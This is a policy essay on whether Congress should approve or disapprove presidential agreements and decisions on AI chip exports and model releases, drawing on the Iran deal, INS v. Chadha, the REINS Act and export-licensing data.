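Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, asked the Senate to decide on the Iran deal by simple majority. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, objected and proposed a threshold of 60 votes, according to a floor summary from Senate Democrats. Forty-two senators supported the filibuster, leaving the deal's opponents two votes short of ending debate (Bowman, 2015, *Effort to Reject Iran Deal Fails in US Senate*). McConnell also tried to bar sanctions relief until Iran recognized Israel and released American prisoners, but Democrats blocked that too, with 53 senators voting to proceed and 45 against (Zengerle, 2015).

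The House voted on a bill to approve the deal, not on a resolution of disapproval. Its majority complained that the administration had withheld two side agreements with the IAEA, and brought up the bill so that members would have to vote for or against the deal. The bill failed by 162 votes to 269, with one member voting present (Congressional Record, 2015). Democrats cast all 162 votes in favor, and 25 other Democrats joined the 244 Republicans who voted no, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 493*.

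So the deal went ahead although most members of both houses opposed it. An approval requirement would almost certainly have stopped it. Members may vote differently when their votes decide the outcome, but even if all 25 Democrats had switched, the bill would have had 187 House votes when it needed about 216. In the Senate, the 42 supporters and the four Democrats who voted to end debate add up to 46, also short of a majority. Obama would have needed Republican votes in both houses, and no Republican in either house supported the deal.

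Disapproval review would have saved the deal even without the filibuster, because Obama could have vetoed the resolution. The 58 senators who opposed the deal were nine short of the 67 needed for an override, and the 269 representatives who rejected approval were 19 short of two-thirds of those voting. With about 38 percent support in the House and 42 percent in the Senate, the deal was in the range where the result depends on whether an agreement takes effect or fails by default.

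The votes don't show what would have happened if Obama had needed Congress's approval. He might have negotiated a different deal. A tougher one might have won over some Republicans, or Iran might have refused it.

They also concerned only part of the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) explains that a resolution of disapproval would have barred the president from easing statutory sanctions under the agreement, but would not have cancelled the agreement itself. This gave Congress strong leverage because Iran wanted sanctions relief. Congress would have similar leverage over an AI agreement if the other side wanted something that American law restricts, such as advanced chips.

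### A review the president skipped

The 2015 act has no expiry date, and became relevant again in June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum with Iran to end the war. Iran agreed to keep its nuclear programme unchanged during further talks, and the United States promised immediate waivers for Iranian oil exports. The White House sent Congress the text on 18 June, Arab News reported in *White House sends text of interim US-Iran agreement to US Congress* (2026). Three days later the Treasury issued a licence for the oil, without waiting for the 30 days to pass.

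Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie, law professors who disagree about Iran policy, both write in Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026) that the act appears to cover the memorandum. They also found no sign of the verification assessment or the certification. The administration apparently relied on an unpublished Justice Department opinion. Vice President JD Vance said officials were "quite confident" that they could lift the sanctions temporarily without Congress, according to Semafor.

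A president could avoid an approval requirement in the same way. If he decides that a law does not cover his agreement, he will not wait for a vote, whether the law requires Congress to approve the agreement or lets Congress disapprove it. The Iran act makes this easier because it does not define an agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran". The Congressional Research Service thinks a mere promise to negotiate limits later might arguably fall outside the act.

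A law on agreements "related to AI" would be even vaguer, since many trade and defence agreements could touch on AI. The law would probably work better if it listed the concessions that have to wait for Congress, such as chip licences above a set quantity, whatever the agreement is called.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed on very little that either would have to carry out. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's published account. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the AI Dialogue.

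The difference is harmless in a promise to talk, but it could matter a great deal in a promise to limit "SI." One side might think it had agreed to limit all advanced AI, while the other thought the limit covered only systems beyond human ability.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining the term, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge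 of military AI* (2026).

None of this needed a vote of Congress. If officials drew up a text for the incident channel, it should appear in the State Department's monthly reports, since a crisis line with China matters to foreign policy. The military understanding might never appear there, because it may be only oral and could fall under the exemption for the Defense Department. That exemption does not cover every military subject, as the department did report the earlier understanding among several countries. A senator could write to the secretary of state to ask for the text, if one exists.

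It is hard to object to a president setting up a crisis line without Congress, since the line would protect nobody while approval was pending. The greater risk is that a president makes a much larger promise the same way.

### Chips for the Gulf

The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia already involve large amounts of computing power. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI partnership and a planned data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. In November 2025 the White House announced a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership with Saudi Arabia, which it described as a memorandum of understanding. The same week, the Commerce Department authorized sales to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell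 GB300 chips.

Congress did not vote on the partnerships, which needed no approval, or on the chip exports, which the Commerce Department could license under its ordinary powers. But the Saudi agreement on nuclear reactors had to go before Congress for 90 days, Pajhwok reports.

The leading chip bills would not change this. They restrict sales to China and other adversaries, and Mast's would make exports to the Gulf easier. They would not cover a campus that could hold far more computing power than most single sales to a Chinese company would supply.

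A reasonable argument for leaving Congress out is that the chips arrive in batches, so officials can withhold the next licence if a buyer breaks its terms. That gives them more control over the buyer than Congress would get from a single vote at the start. But officials have to be willing to use that control, and a president who has promised a foreign leader a five-gigawatt campus may not want to stop halfway.

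### Agreements that restrain AI

Requiring Congress to approve an agreement is cautious when the agreement sends chips abroad, because the chips stay at home if Congress does nothing. The same requirement is risky when the agreement limits dangerous AI, because without approval the limit never starts and developers carry on as before.

Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026) raises this objection even against disapproval review. It argues that the 2015 act left Trump to choose between ignoring the law and delaying sanctions relief on which a ceasefire and a nuclear freeze depended, and that Congress should repeal it.

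A member who opposed the memorandum could answer that it also gave billions of dollars to an enemy. Agreements with a rival usually include concessions as well as limits, because the rival wants something in return. Classifying whole agreements as either restraining or permitting would therefore cause disputes over nearly every important one.

American law makes it harder for the president to promise some limits on AI than to promise chip exports, for which he needs only export licences. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the government from accepting an obligation to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or a further act of Congress. A binding limit on military AI might well fall under that rule. A limit on civilian labs would probably need a law too, because no statute clearly lets the president tell a company how large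 a model it can train. He could press the labs informally, as he did in June, but China would have little reason to trust a limit that depended on informal pressure.

Limits are still possible under the 1961 rule. President Nixon signed an interim agreement on nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union in May 1972, and Congress approved it that September. That vote and the one on nuclear cooperation with India suggest that Congress can approve an agreement quickly when members of both parties support it. Congress would not have approved the Iran deal, because only one party supported it.

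A law could apply different defaults to different parts of an agreement. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap their largest training runs for three years and admit inspectors, and China can buy 200,000 H200 chips a year in return. Congress could authorize the president in advance to start the cap and inspections at once, with both lapsing after a year unless Congress votes to continue them. The chip sales could not begin until Congress approved them.

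China might not accept an agreement in which it stops first and receives the chips later. Iran accepted that order, shipping out 98 percent of its enriched uranium and pouring concrete into a reactor core before the United States and the European Union suspended their sanctions in January 2016. But Congress's time to disapprove the deal had already passed by then, so Iran ran less risk that Congress would block the sanctions relief. Negotiators could reduce the risk for China by asking Congress to approve the sales in advance, with a batch of chips to follow each successful inspection.

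A president would also be tempted to describe every clause as a safety measure. To avoid disputes over labels, the law could require approval for any clause that permits an export, disclosure or payment that would otherwise be illegal.

A limit on training could also hurt American labs, which would lose ground for nothing if China cheated. That risk is a good reason to insist on inspections and an expiry date, but it hardly justifies blocking the limit from the start, since the United States could drop it and resume training.

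### Leaving an agreement

Both kinds of review apply when an agreement begins but usually not when it ends. Trump took the United States out of the Iran deal in 2018, although inspectors had verified Iran's compliance, and he did not need a vote in Congress to do so. Iran later enriched uranium to much higher levels.

The 2015 act gave Congress a way to help end the deal. The president had to certify Iran's compliance every 90 days. If he did not, the party leaders in Congress had 60 days to introduce a bill restoring the sanctions, which Congress would consider under an expedited procedure. Trump declined to certify in October 2017, Congress passed no such bill, and he left the deal on his own seven months later. The act had no matching procedure for members who wanted to keep the United States in the deal.

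The 2026 memorandum broke down much faster. The Treasury revoked the oil licence on 7 July, 16 days after issuing it, and Just Security's *Decoding the Treasury Department’s Actions on Iran* (2026) described the memorandum as "apparently obsolete". The sanctions relief started and stopped before the 30-day review would have ended.

An easy exit is mostly an advantage in a chip deal, because the president can stop deliveries if the buyer misuses the chips it has. It is a serious weakness in an agreement to limit AI, because a lab with its chips and data ready could begin a large training run on the day its government left. Other governments would also offer less in return for an American promise that the next president could drop.

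Congress has required approval for withdrawal from a treaty before. In the defence act for fiscal year 2024, it barred the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. A similar clause for an AI agreement would keep the limit in place if Congress did nothing.

Such a clause would need an exception for cheating. It might let the president suspend the limit for 90 days after showing the committees evidence of a serious violation. The limit would then resume unless Congress voted to end it. A president who wanted to leave the agreement would probably argue that the Constitution lets the president decide alone.

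## What the Constitution allows

The Constitution permits both disapproval review and an approval requirement if Congress acts by passing a law. For half a century, Congress used a simpler method, in which one house, both houses or a committee could cancel a decision without the president's involvement. The Supreme Court held that method unconstitutional in a case about a student who had overstayed his visa.

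### Chadha's deportation

Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because he had lived in the country for seven years, was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if he had to leave. By law, either house of Congress could cancel the suspension with a resolution.

The Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983) recounts how the House did so. On 12 December 1975, a week before its power over the case ran out, a subcommittee chairman introduced a resolution against Chadha and five others, whom his committee had picked from 340 cases. Four days later the House passed it without debate, a recorded vote or a printed text.

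Seven of the nine justices sided with Chadha. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of them, reasoned that the House had altered the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, which Congress can do only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president. The Constitution lets one house act alone in four cases (bringing an impeachment, trying it, confirming appointments and consenting to treaties), and overruling an official is not one of them. Two weeks later the Court struck down a veto that needed both houses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), so Congress cannot overrule an official by concurrent resolution either.

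Justice Byron White dissented. Agencies make rules with the force of law although neither house votes on them and the president does not sign them. If Congress can give agencies that power, White argued, it can surely keep a check on how they use it. Without the legislative veto, he warned, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed laws or surrender lawmaking to the agencies.

White had good evidence that the veto was useful. Presidents had sent Congress 115 plans to reorganize the government under laws with a legislative veto, and Congress had rejected 23 of them, or one in five. By contrast, Congress has never blocked an arms sale. But *Chevron and Chadha* (Postell, 2026) describes a 1975 energy law that let either house stop certain actions within 15 days. Presidents submitted eleven, and Congress stopped none. Burger was willing to concede that the veto was useful, but held that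 this did not make it constitutional.

### From a majority to two-thirds

Congress then rewrote its main review laws. In 1985 it replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution in its laws on national emergencies and nuclear cooperation agreements. It did the same for arms sales in February 1986, eight weeks before Reagan proposed a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. Under the old wording, the votes against that sale in May would have stopped it. Instead, Reagan vetoed the resolution, and opponents of the sale fell one vote short in the Senate of overriding him.

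The change mattered just as much for emergencies. The original text of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act let Congress end a president's emergency powers by concurrent resolution (quoted in Legal Planet, *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!*, 2026). In 2019 Congress passed a resolution to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed it and Congress could not override him (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks*, 2026). In 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, which he had already planned to end a month later.

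The Court also left the president with the powers that Congress had granted on condition that it could veto their use. In Chadha's case, it struck down the veto but kept the rest of the law. Justice William Rehnquist objected that Congress would not have wanted the rest of the law without the veto. Lower courts have mostly followed the majority, but in 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the president's power to defer spending along with Congress's veto over it.

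Postell wants the Court to reconsider its ban on legislative vetoes. He argues that if an agency's decision is lawmaking, Congress should not have been able to delegate it, and if it is not, cancelling it is not lawmaking either, so a single house can do it. This is a strong criticism of the Court's logic but a poor basis for a bill, because lower courts have to strike down such vetoes until the Court overrules itself. Postell would also keep the ban if the Court revived strict limits on delegation.

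Congress has kept writing such vetoes into law anyway. One survey counted nearly 1,000 between the 1983 decision and the end of 2013, apparently including spending provisions that Congress repeats every year. Agencies often comply because the committees that claim a veto also control their budgets. An appropriations committee could likewise demand to approve large chip licences, and the Commerce Department might agree. But the department could stop complying whenever a sale mattered enough to the president, and no court would make it resume.

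### Whether Congress can take a power back

The Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff decision, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, revived the argument about what Congress lost. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that once the Court reads a doubtful statute as giving the president a power, Congress may find it "almost impossible" to take that power back, because presidents will veto any attempt. He therefore wants courts to require clear language before accepting that Congress has handed over an extraordinary power.

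Dreeben and colleagues reply that Congress has other tools, such as withholding money, and that it sometimes takes powers back. The National Emergencies Act, which became law in 1976 and ended four old emergencies, passed the House by 388 to 5. The defence act for 2026 repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war in Iraq. These examples show that Gorsuch overstates how hard it is for Congress to take powers back. But doing so can take a long time, since Congress took 34 years to repeal the 1991 authorization.

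Under Gorsuch's approach, a court could require clear authority from Congress for an order on frontier models like the one that made Anthropic get an export licence in June. If the court found none, the president would need a new law to issue another such order. The result would resemble an approval requirement, even though Congress had never voted to create one.

### Approval and the REINS Act

An approval requirement passes the test in INS v. Chadha because Congress approves a decision by joint resolution, which both houses pass and the president signs. If Congress does nothing, nobody's legal rights change. The requirement is more controversial when it applies to powers that agencies already have.

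The REINS Act would require Congress to approve each major federal rule, meaning one with a large economic impact, by joint resolution before the rule could take effect. The House has repeatedly passed versions of the bill, but it has never become law. Adler argues in *Would the REINS Act Rein In Federal Regulation?* that presidents of both parties have used rules to carry out policies that Congress had declined to pass.

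Defenders of the bill argue that because Congress could completely take away agencies' power to make major rules, it can also take that power away and offer to consider each rule as a proposal. In their view, a proposal that one house declines to vote on fails for the same reason most bills do.

Critics answer that the bill would in effect restore the one-house veto, because either house could block a finished rule by not acting on it. Levin makes this argument in *The REINS Act*, according to the Congressional Research Service. He also argues that major rules would be more than proposals, because agencies would still have to make them by the same procedure as every other rule. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Why the REINS Act Is Unconstitutional* adds that an approved rule would not become a law. A court could still strike it down for the agency's mistakes, and the agency could still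 amend it. On this view, Congress would be taking part in the agency's decision instead of legislating.

The argument from one house's inaction is the weaker of these. It rests on the bill's practical effect, the test White wanted to apply to the deportation law. He pointed out that Chadha could stay permanently only if the executive branch, the House and the Senate all accepted it, just as if Congress had passed a law for him. The majority instead looked at the form of the House's action, and a joint resolution has the correct form.

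The argument about the status of an approved rule is stronger, but Congress can permit something without writing its contents into law. In 2008, for instance, it approved the nuclear agreement with India without turning the agreement into a statute. Courts would probably uphold the REINS Act, though none has ruled on anything like it.

The Congressional Research Service considers an approval vote constitutionally safest when officials have only proposed an action, and riskier when Congress leaves their authority in place and adds a vote. Krishnamoorthi's chip bill has the Commerce Department approve a sale before Congress votes on it, which exposes the bill to a constitutional objection. The sponsors could remove most of the risk by banning the sales and letting the department only recommend exceptions.

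### Waiting periods and congressional watchdogs

Burger's opinion referred favourably to laws that make officials report a decision and then wait, so a fixed wait of 30 or 60 days is safe. Waits that grow longer when Congress acts are less certain to be constitutional. The Iran review act and a 2017 law on Russia sanctions both lengthen the wait if the two houses pass a resolution of disapproval.

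The objection is that Congress extends the president's waiting period by a vote, without his signature. The defence is that the extra days serve only to give him time to sign or veto the resolution, as the Constitution requires. No court has decided the question. For chip exports, Congress could avoid it by setting a single waiting period long enough for a veto and an override.

Congress also cannot give the decision to a body it controls. In 1986 it gave nine of its members a veto over the plans of Washington's airport authority, saying that they served as individuals who represented airport users. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1991. Congress then replaced the veto with the power to make recommendations that would delay a plan while Congress reviewed it, and an appeals court struck that down too. The Supreme Court also ruled that the head of Congress's audit office could not order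 budget cuts, because Congress can remove him.

Congress's audit office can pause a disputed government contract while it investigates. Two appeals courts upheld this power because a losing bidder starts the process, the pause has a time limit and the agency can go ahead if the need is urgent. For AI, the office could certainly check the Commerce Department's certificates and report errors. It might be able to pause a shipment briefly after an outside complaint. It could not refuse a chip licence or forbid the release of a model.

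### The guaranteed vote is only a house rule

A statute can bar a chip sale until Congress approves it, and that bar binds the president until a new law removes it. If the same statute also requires Congress to vote on the sale, that requirement is much weaker, because either house can set it aside.

The House can easily escape such a promise, as it did in March 2025. The National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution ending an emergency. The House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against one of Trump's tariff emergencies, so the deadline could not force a vote.

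So when drafters decide what happens if Congress doesn't act, they should assume that the guaranteed vote may not take place. A clause that lets a sale proceed if Congress misses its deadline would protect exporters from a cancelled vote, but it would turn an approval requirement back into disapproval review.

### Votes on one company

Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win, but for a different reason. He thought the House had acted as a court when it decided that six particular people did not meet the legal standard. It gave them no hearing or lawyer, and no rule bound its decision. Powell connected this to the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial.

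Powell wrote only for himself, and Congress can still pass laws about individuals. Companies can invoke the ban on bills of attainder in some courts, but they seldom win. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a New York law that made one power company, Consolidated Edison, bear the cost of a nuclear plant's shutdown after the legislature had blamed the company for it. In 2018 another court upheld a ban on the Russian firm Kaspersky's software in federal agencies, because Congress wanted to prevent spying, not punish the firm. In December 2024 the same court rejected TikTok's claims of attainder and unequal treatment, although the law named TikTok.

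A resolution against a single chip sale therefore looks fairly safe. It withholds permission to export, which nobody has a right to, and Congress has voted on individual arms sales since the 1970s. A law against one company's model is riskier, because it could shut down the company's main business at home. Courts would probably uphold it if it rested on test results and let the company return with a safer model, but they might not if members had spent the debate denouncing the company's politics.

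An approval requirement largely avoids this problem, because if Congress does not vote, there is no law aimed at the company for it to challenge. That may suit the drafters, but it is not much fairer to the company, which would get neither a reason nor a hearing.

### Whether model weights are speech

Approval is much harder to defend if releasing a model counts as speech, because courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get permission before they publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to decide within a short fixed period and that a prompt court ruling had to be available.

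Courts have protected computer code as speech in some cases. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licences for encryption code were an unlawful prior restraint, but the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case and never decided it. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001 a third appeals court allowed a ban on posting code that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the code did.

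Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. They are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, and people share them mainly to run the model. But researchers also publish weights for others to study, and a model's output is mostly words. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling that January suggests how a national security case might go. The Court assumed that the law affected free speech but upheld it because Congress had good reason to worry about China's access to users' data.

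Courts would probably use the same reasoning to uphold a licence requirement based on whether a model can help build a weapon, but they would almost certainly strike down one based on the political opinions in its output. The case for a licence is also stronger when a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, since that looks less like publishing.

If a court did treat weights as speech, a regulator could still meet the *Freedman* test with a deadline and a quick appeal. Congress could not meet it, because neither house can be forced to vote. This is another reason to leave decisions about individual models to an agency, and to give the agency a deadline.

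### What belongs to the president

The president's lawyers will often respond to a review law by citing his powers over foreign affairs. That argument is weak for chip exports because, as Gorsuch notes, the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, while the president negotiates treaties and commands the armed forces. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, would have read the president's powers more broadly whenever a statute concerns foreign affairs. Lawfare suggests that "maybe" some justices now look instead at which branch holds the power in question.

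If they do, Congress has strong authority to review what Americans can export or what a lab must do in the United States. Its authority is much weaker if it tries to stop the president from talking to China about AI or to dictate his negotiating position. A limit on military AI falls in between, because Congress makes rules for the armed forces and the president commands them. Congress's power to require approval of a non-binding promise is also doubtful, at least where the president could keep the promise using only his own powers.

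The courts also haven't settled whether Congress can stop the president from leaving an agreement. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, without deciding whether he needed Congress's consent. A clause that keeps limits on American labs in force as domestic law after a withdrawal would be safer than one that forbids withdrawal, because only a new law could repeal those limits.

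### Safe, doubtful and barred designs

| Design | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress and a fixed wait | Safe | The Supreme Court has accepted it |
| Joint resolution against a chip sale | Safe | Both houses vote and the president can veto |
| Ban on chip sales, with exceptions by joint resolution | Safe | Congress controls foreign commerce and has delegated nothing |
| Approval vote added to a power an agency keeps | Probably safe | No court has ruled on the REINS Act's design |
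| Wait that grows longer after a vote of Congress | Doubtful | Congress delays the president without his signature |
| Law against one company's model | Doubtful | It may count as punishment |
| Agency licence for publishing weights | Doubtful | It depends on whether weights are speech |
| Vote of Congress before each model release | Very doubtful | A company could wait forever without a decision |
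| Approval vote for non-binding promises, or for withdrawal | Doubtful | The president may have the power alone |
| Veto by one house, both houses without the president, or a committee | Barred | The ruling in Chadha's case and those that followed |
| Decision by members of Congress or an officer they can remove | Barred | The airport and budget rulings |

Congress can also decide in advance what happens if a court strikes down a doubtful provision. Under the 1986 airport law, if a court stopped the board of members of Congress from acting, the airport authority could not take the actions the board was meant to review. A chip law could likewise suspend the department's power to license covered chips if a court struck down the review procedure. Without such a clause, a court would probably remove the review and leave the licensing power, so the exports would go ahead with no check from Congress.

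## Whether Congress can act in time

Even a review process that the courts would uphold is useless if Congress can't vote before the decision takes effect. Voting in time is hardest for AI models, because developers release them so often. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind had released four models in the seven weeks to the middle of that month. That is about one every 12 days.

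| Review | Waiting period | Google releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Arms sale to a close partner | 15 calendar days | 1 |
| Other arms sales, or a chip licence under Mast's original bill | 30 calendar days | 2 |
| Iran deal of 2015, or a summer chip licence under the later bills | 60 calendar days | 5 |
| 123 agreement | 90 days, with pauses for long adjournments | At least 7 |
| Trade agreement | Up to 90 days of session | About 17 |

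The last row is so high because only days when Congress meets count as days of session. In 2024, the 60 days of session in the lookback period for federal rules spanned nearly five months, so 90 days of session would take about seven months.

Counting every release overstates the problem, because Congress would have far fewer decisions to make if it reviewed only flagship models. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Flash models are meant for quick, cheap answers and that the best of them ranked only tenth on Artificial Analysis's index. Google had expected to release its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June but still had not by early September. However, a review limited to flagships might miss some dangerous models. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google launched three small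 models on one day in July, mainly to improve efficiency and price. One was called Flash Cyber, and a cheap model that is good at hacking could deserve more scrutiny than a large general one.

A review period counted in calendar days can also run out during a recess. The 30-day review of an arms sale continues through recesses, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate committee's 10 days to report a resolution exclude certain adjournments. Mast's original chip bill borrows this procedure. If the Commerce Department notified Congress of a sale on 1 August, just as the Senate left for five weeks, it could issue the licence on 31 August, before any senator had a chance to force the resolution out of committee. The later versions of the bill extend the wait in summer, but not for a notice sent just before Christmas.

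### The wait at the Commerce Department

Chip export licensing is slow enough for Congress to keep up. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The bureau calls this expeditious and compares it with 60 days in 2024, while its critics point to 38 days in 2023. Chip licences for allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

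CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* sets out the official timetable. The bureau has nine days for a first look, other agencies have 30 days to comment, and the bureau must decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president. A 30-day wait for Congress would bring the average processing time to 92 days. The Senate bill does not specify whether the 90-day clock stops during the wait, and its sponsors should clarify this.

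Approved chips may also take months to ship. Shepardson and Freifeld report that by May 2026 the department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any. A thirty-day review would not have delayed those buyers. Most of the delay that exporters complain about comes from the department, which has lost roughly a fifth of its staff, according to a July letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

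### How many votes

The documents that Mast published in November allow a rough estimate of how many chip sales Congress would have to review. Sellers had asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Those approvals covered 21 applications by 11 May, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı*. The administration had loosened its policy about four months earlier, which suggests a rate of around 60 licences a year.

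If five leading developers each release four important models a year, Congress would have 20 model decisions to make annually. If it reviewed every release and each developer kept up Google's autumn pace, it would have about 150.

We also assume that the Senate sits eight hours a day for 160 days a year, or 1,280 hours, and that every resolution takes the full 11 hours the arms sales law allows, one on the motion to take it from committee and ten on the resolution itself.

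| | Decisions a year | Senate hours to vote on all | Share of the Senate's year | Hours for the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences for China | 60 | 660 | 52% | 66 |
| Models, four per developer | 20 | 220 | 17% | 22 |
| Models, at Google's autumn pace | 150 | 1,650 | 129% | 165 |

These are upper limits, since most resolutions would take far less than 11 hours. If Congress reviewed only the riskiest tenth, chips and models together would take 11 to 29 working days, which is a lot of time for one subject but possible.

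The chip figure could easily be too low. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. If Congress reviewed those licences too, the number of chip licences before it could be several times higher.

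Someone also has to pick the riskiest tenth of cases. Under disapproval review, members do this by choosing which cases to contest, so the workload stays small even if the law doesn't define the riskiest cases. An approval requirement would need that definition in the law. For chips, quantity is a reasonable starting point. Tencent and its affiliates alone received approval for 150,000 chips, about a sixth of the total. The threshold should apply to each buyer's total purchases over a year, since a seller could otherwise split one order of 150,000 into fifteen of 10,000. Models have no comparable measure, because nobody knows which ones are the riskiest until someone has tested them. An agency would have to sort them before Congress could vote.

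### What a month costs and saves

Waiting is more valuable when a mistake can't be undone, as when chips are shipped or model weights are published. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, although users keep whatever they have already learned from it.

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and a month's delay would cost its users $50 million. The model has a 2 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm if released, and a month of review has a 50 percent chance of catching the danger and stopping the release. The review would then prevent $100 million of expected harm, twice what it costs.

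Now suppose the developer keeps the same model on its servers and would withdraw it after a tenth of the harm had happened. The review would prevent only $10 million of harm and wouldn't be worth the wait. The benefit also depends on how much reviewers can learn during the wait. If they had a 5 percent chance of catching the danger instead of 50 percent, reviewing the published weights would also prevent only $10 million of harm.

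For chips, exporters say the main harm from delay is lost customers. In an August survey by an association of American companies that trade with China, some firms had waited one to two years for a licence, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). Most said comparable licences used to take one to three months. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) reports from the same survey that 82 percent of firms with delayed products said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order.

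That figure probably overstates the cost for advanced AI chips. The survey covered many kinds of goods, most of which buyers can already get in China, and the firms that answered want faster licences. If McGuire is right that the best American chips were five times as powerful as Huawei's, a Chinese buyer would lose a lot of computing power by switching. A month's wait might not drive such a buyer away, but an approval requirement with no date for the vote might.

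All of these reviews start only when a developer tries to release a model. Google's staff could have used early versions of Gemini 3.5 Pro all summer while the public waited. If the danger is that someone steals the weights, or that the model causes harm while the company uses it internally, a vote on the release comes too late under either default. The review would have to start when training ends or when staff first use the model. The SAFE AI Act draft attempts this with its tests before internal use. An agency with testers inside the company would know when to start the review, but Congress rarely would.

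### What Congress can learn in 30 days

Congress has little technical help of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service still advise members on technology, but neither is set up to test a frontier model in a month. If 60 chip licences came in each year and each took 30 days to review, the committees would be reviewing about five at any time.

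Reviewing chip sales seems manageable because much of the important information is in documents. Mast's documents show approvals for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as Chinese military companies. He also says that Nvidia proposed to rely on possible smuggling fronts. Staff can notice such things without knowing how a chip works. The problem was timing. The department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications by July, but the public did not see the details until November, six months after the approvals. Notice before each licence was issued would have helped even without a vote in Congress.

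Reviewing documents has limits, though. The bureau made 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in fiscal year 2025, but only 54 came before it issued a licence, and the rest came after the goods had shipped. Unless a chip law requires officials to visit the buyer first, Congress would spend its 30 days reading promises that no official had checked on site.

Models are much harder to review. In 30 days, experts can run prepared tests and try to get a model to help with an attack or a weapon. If they succeed, they have shown a danger, but failure shows little, since a user with better tools or more patience may succeed later. A month of testing therefore gives better grounds for stopping a model than for declaring it safe. If members had to approve every release, they would be vouching for safety that the tests could not establish. They might refuse for that reason or, more likely, vote as their party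 leaders told them. If Congress instead had the power to block releases, members would need evidence of danger, which a short evaluation can supply.

The finding may also soon be out of date. By the time Congress had read a report on one of Google's autumn models, the company would have released its next model.

### Saving time

Thresholds reduce the number of cases, but they go out of date. In 2025 the bureau restricted Nvidia's H20, which the previous administration had let companies export without a licence. The bureau can act quickly, and published its November rule three days after filing it, but the Senate bill would make it wait at least two years before changing the definition of a covered chip.

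A fixed threshold for chips tends to become too strict, because chips that were exceptional when Congress set it become ordinary. This does little harm under disapproval review, since members can ignore the extra notices, but an approval requirement would make each of those chips wait for a vote.

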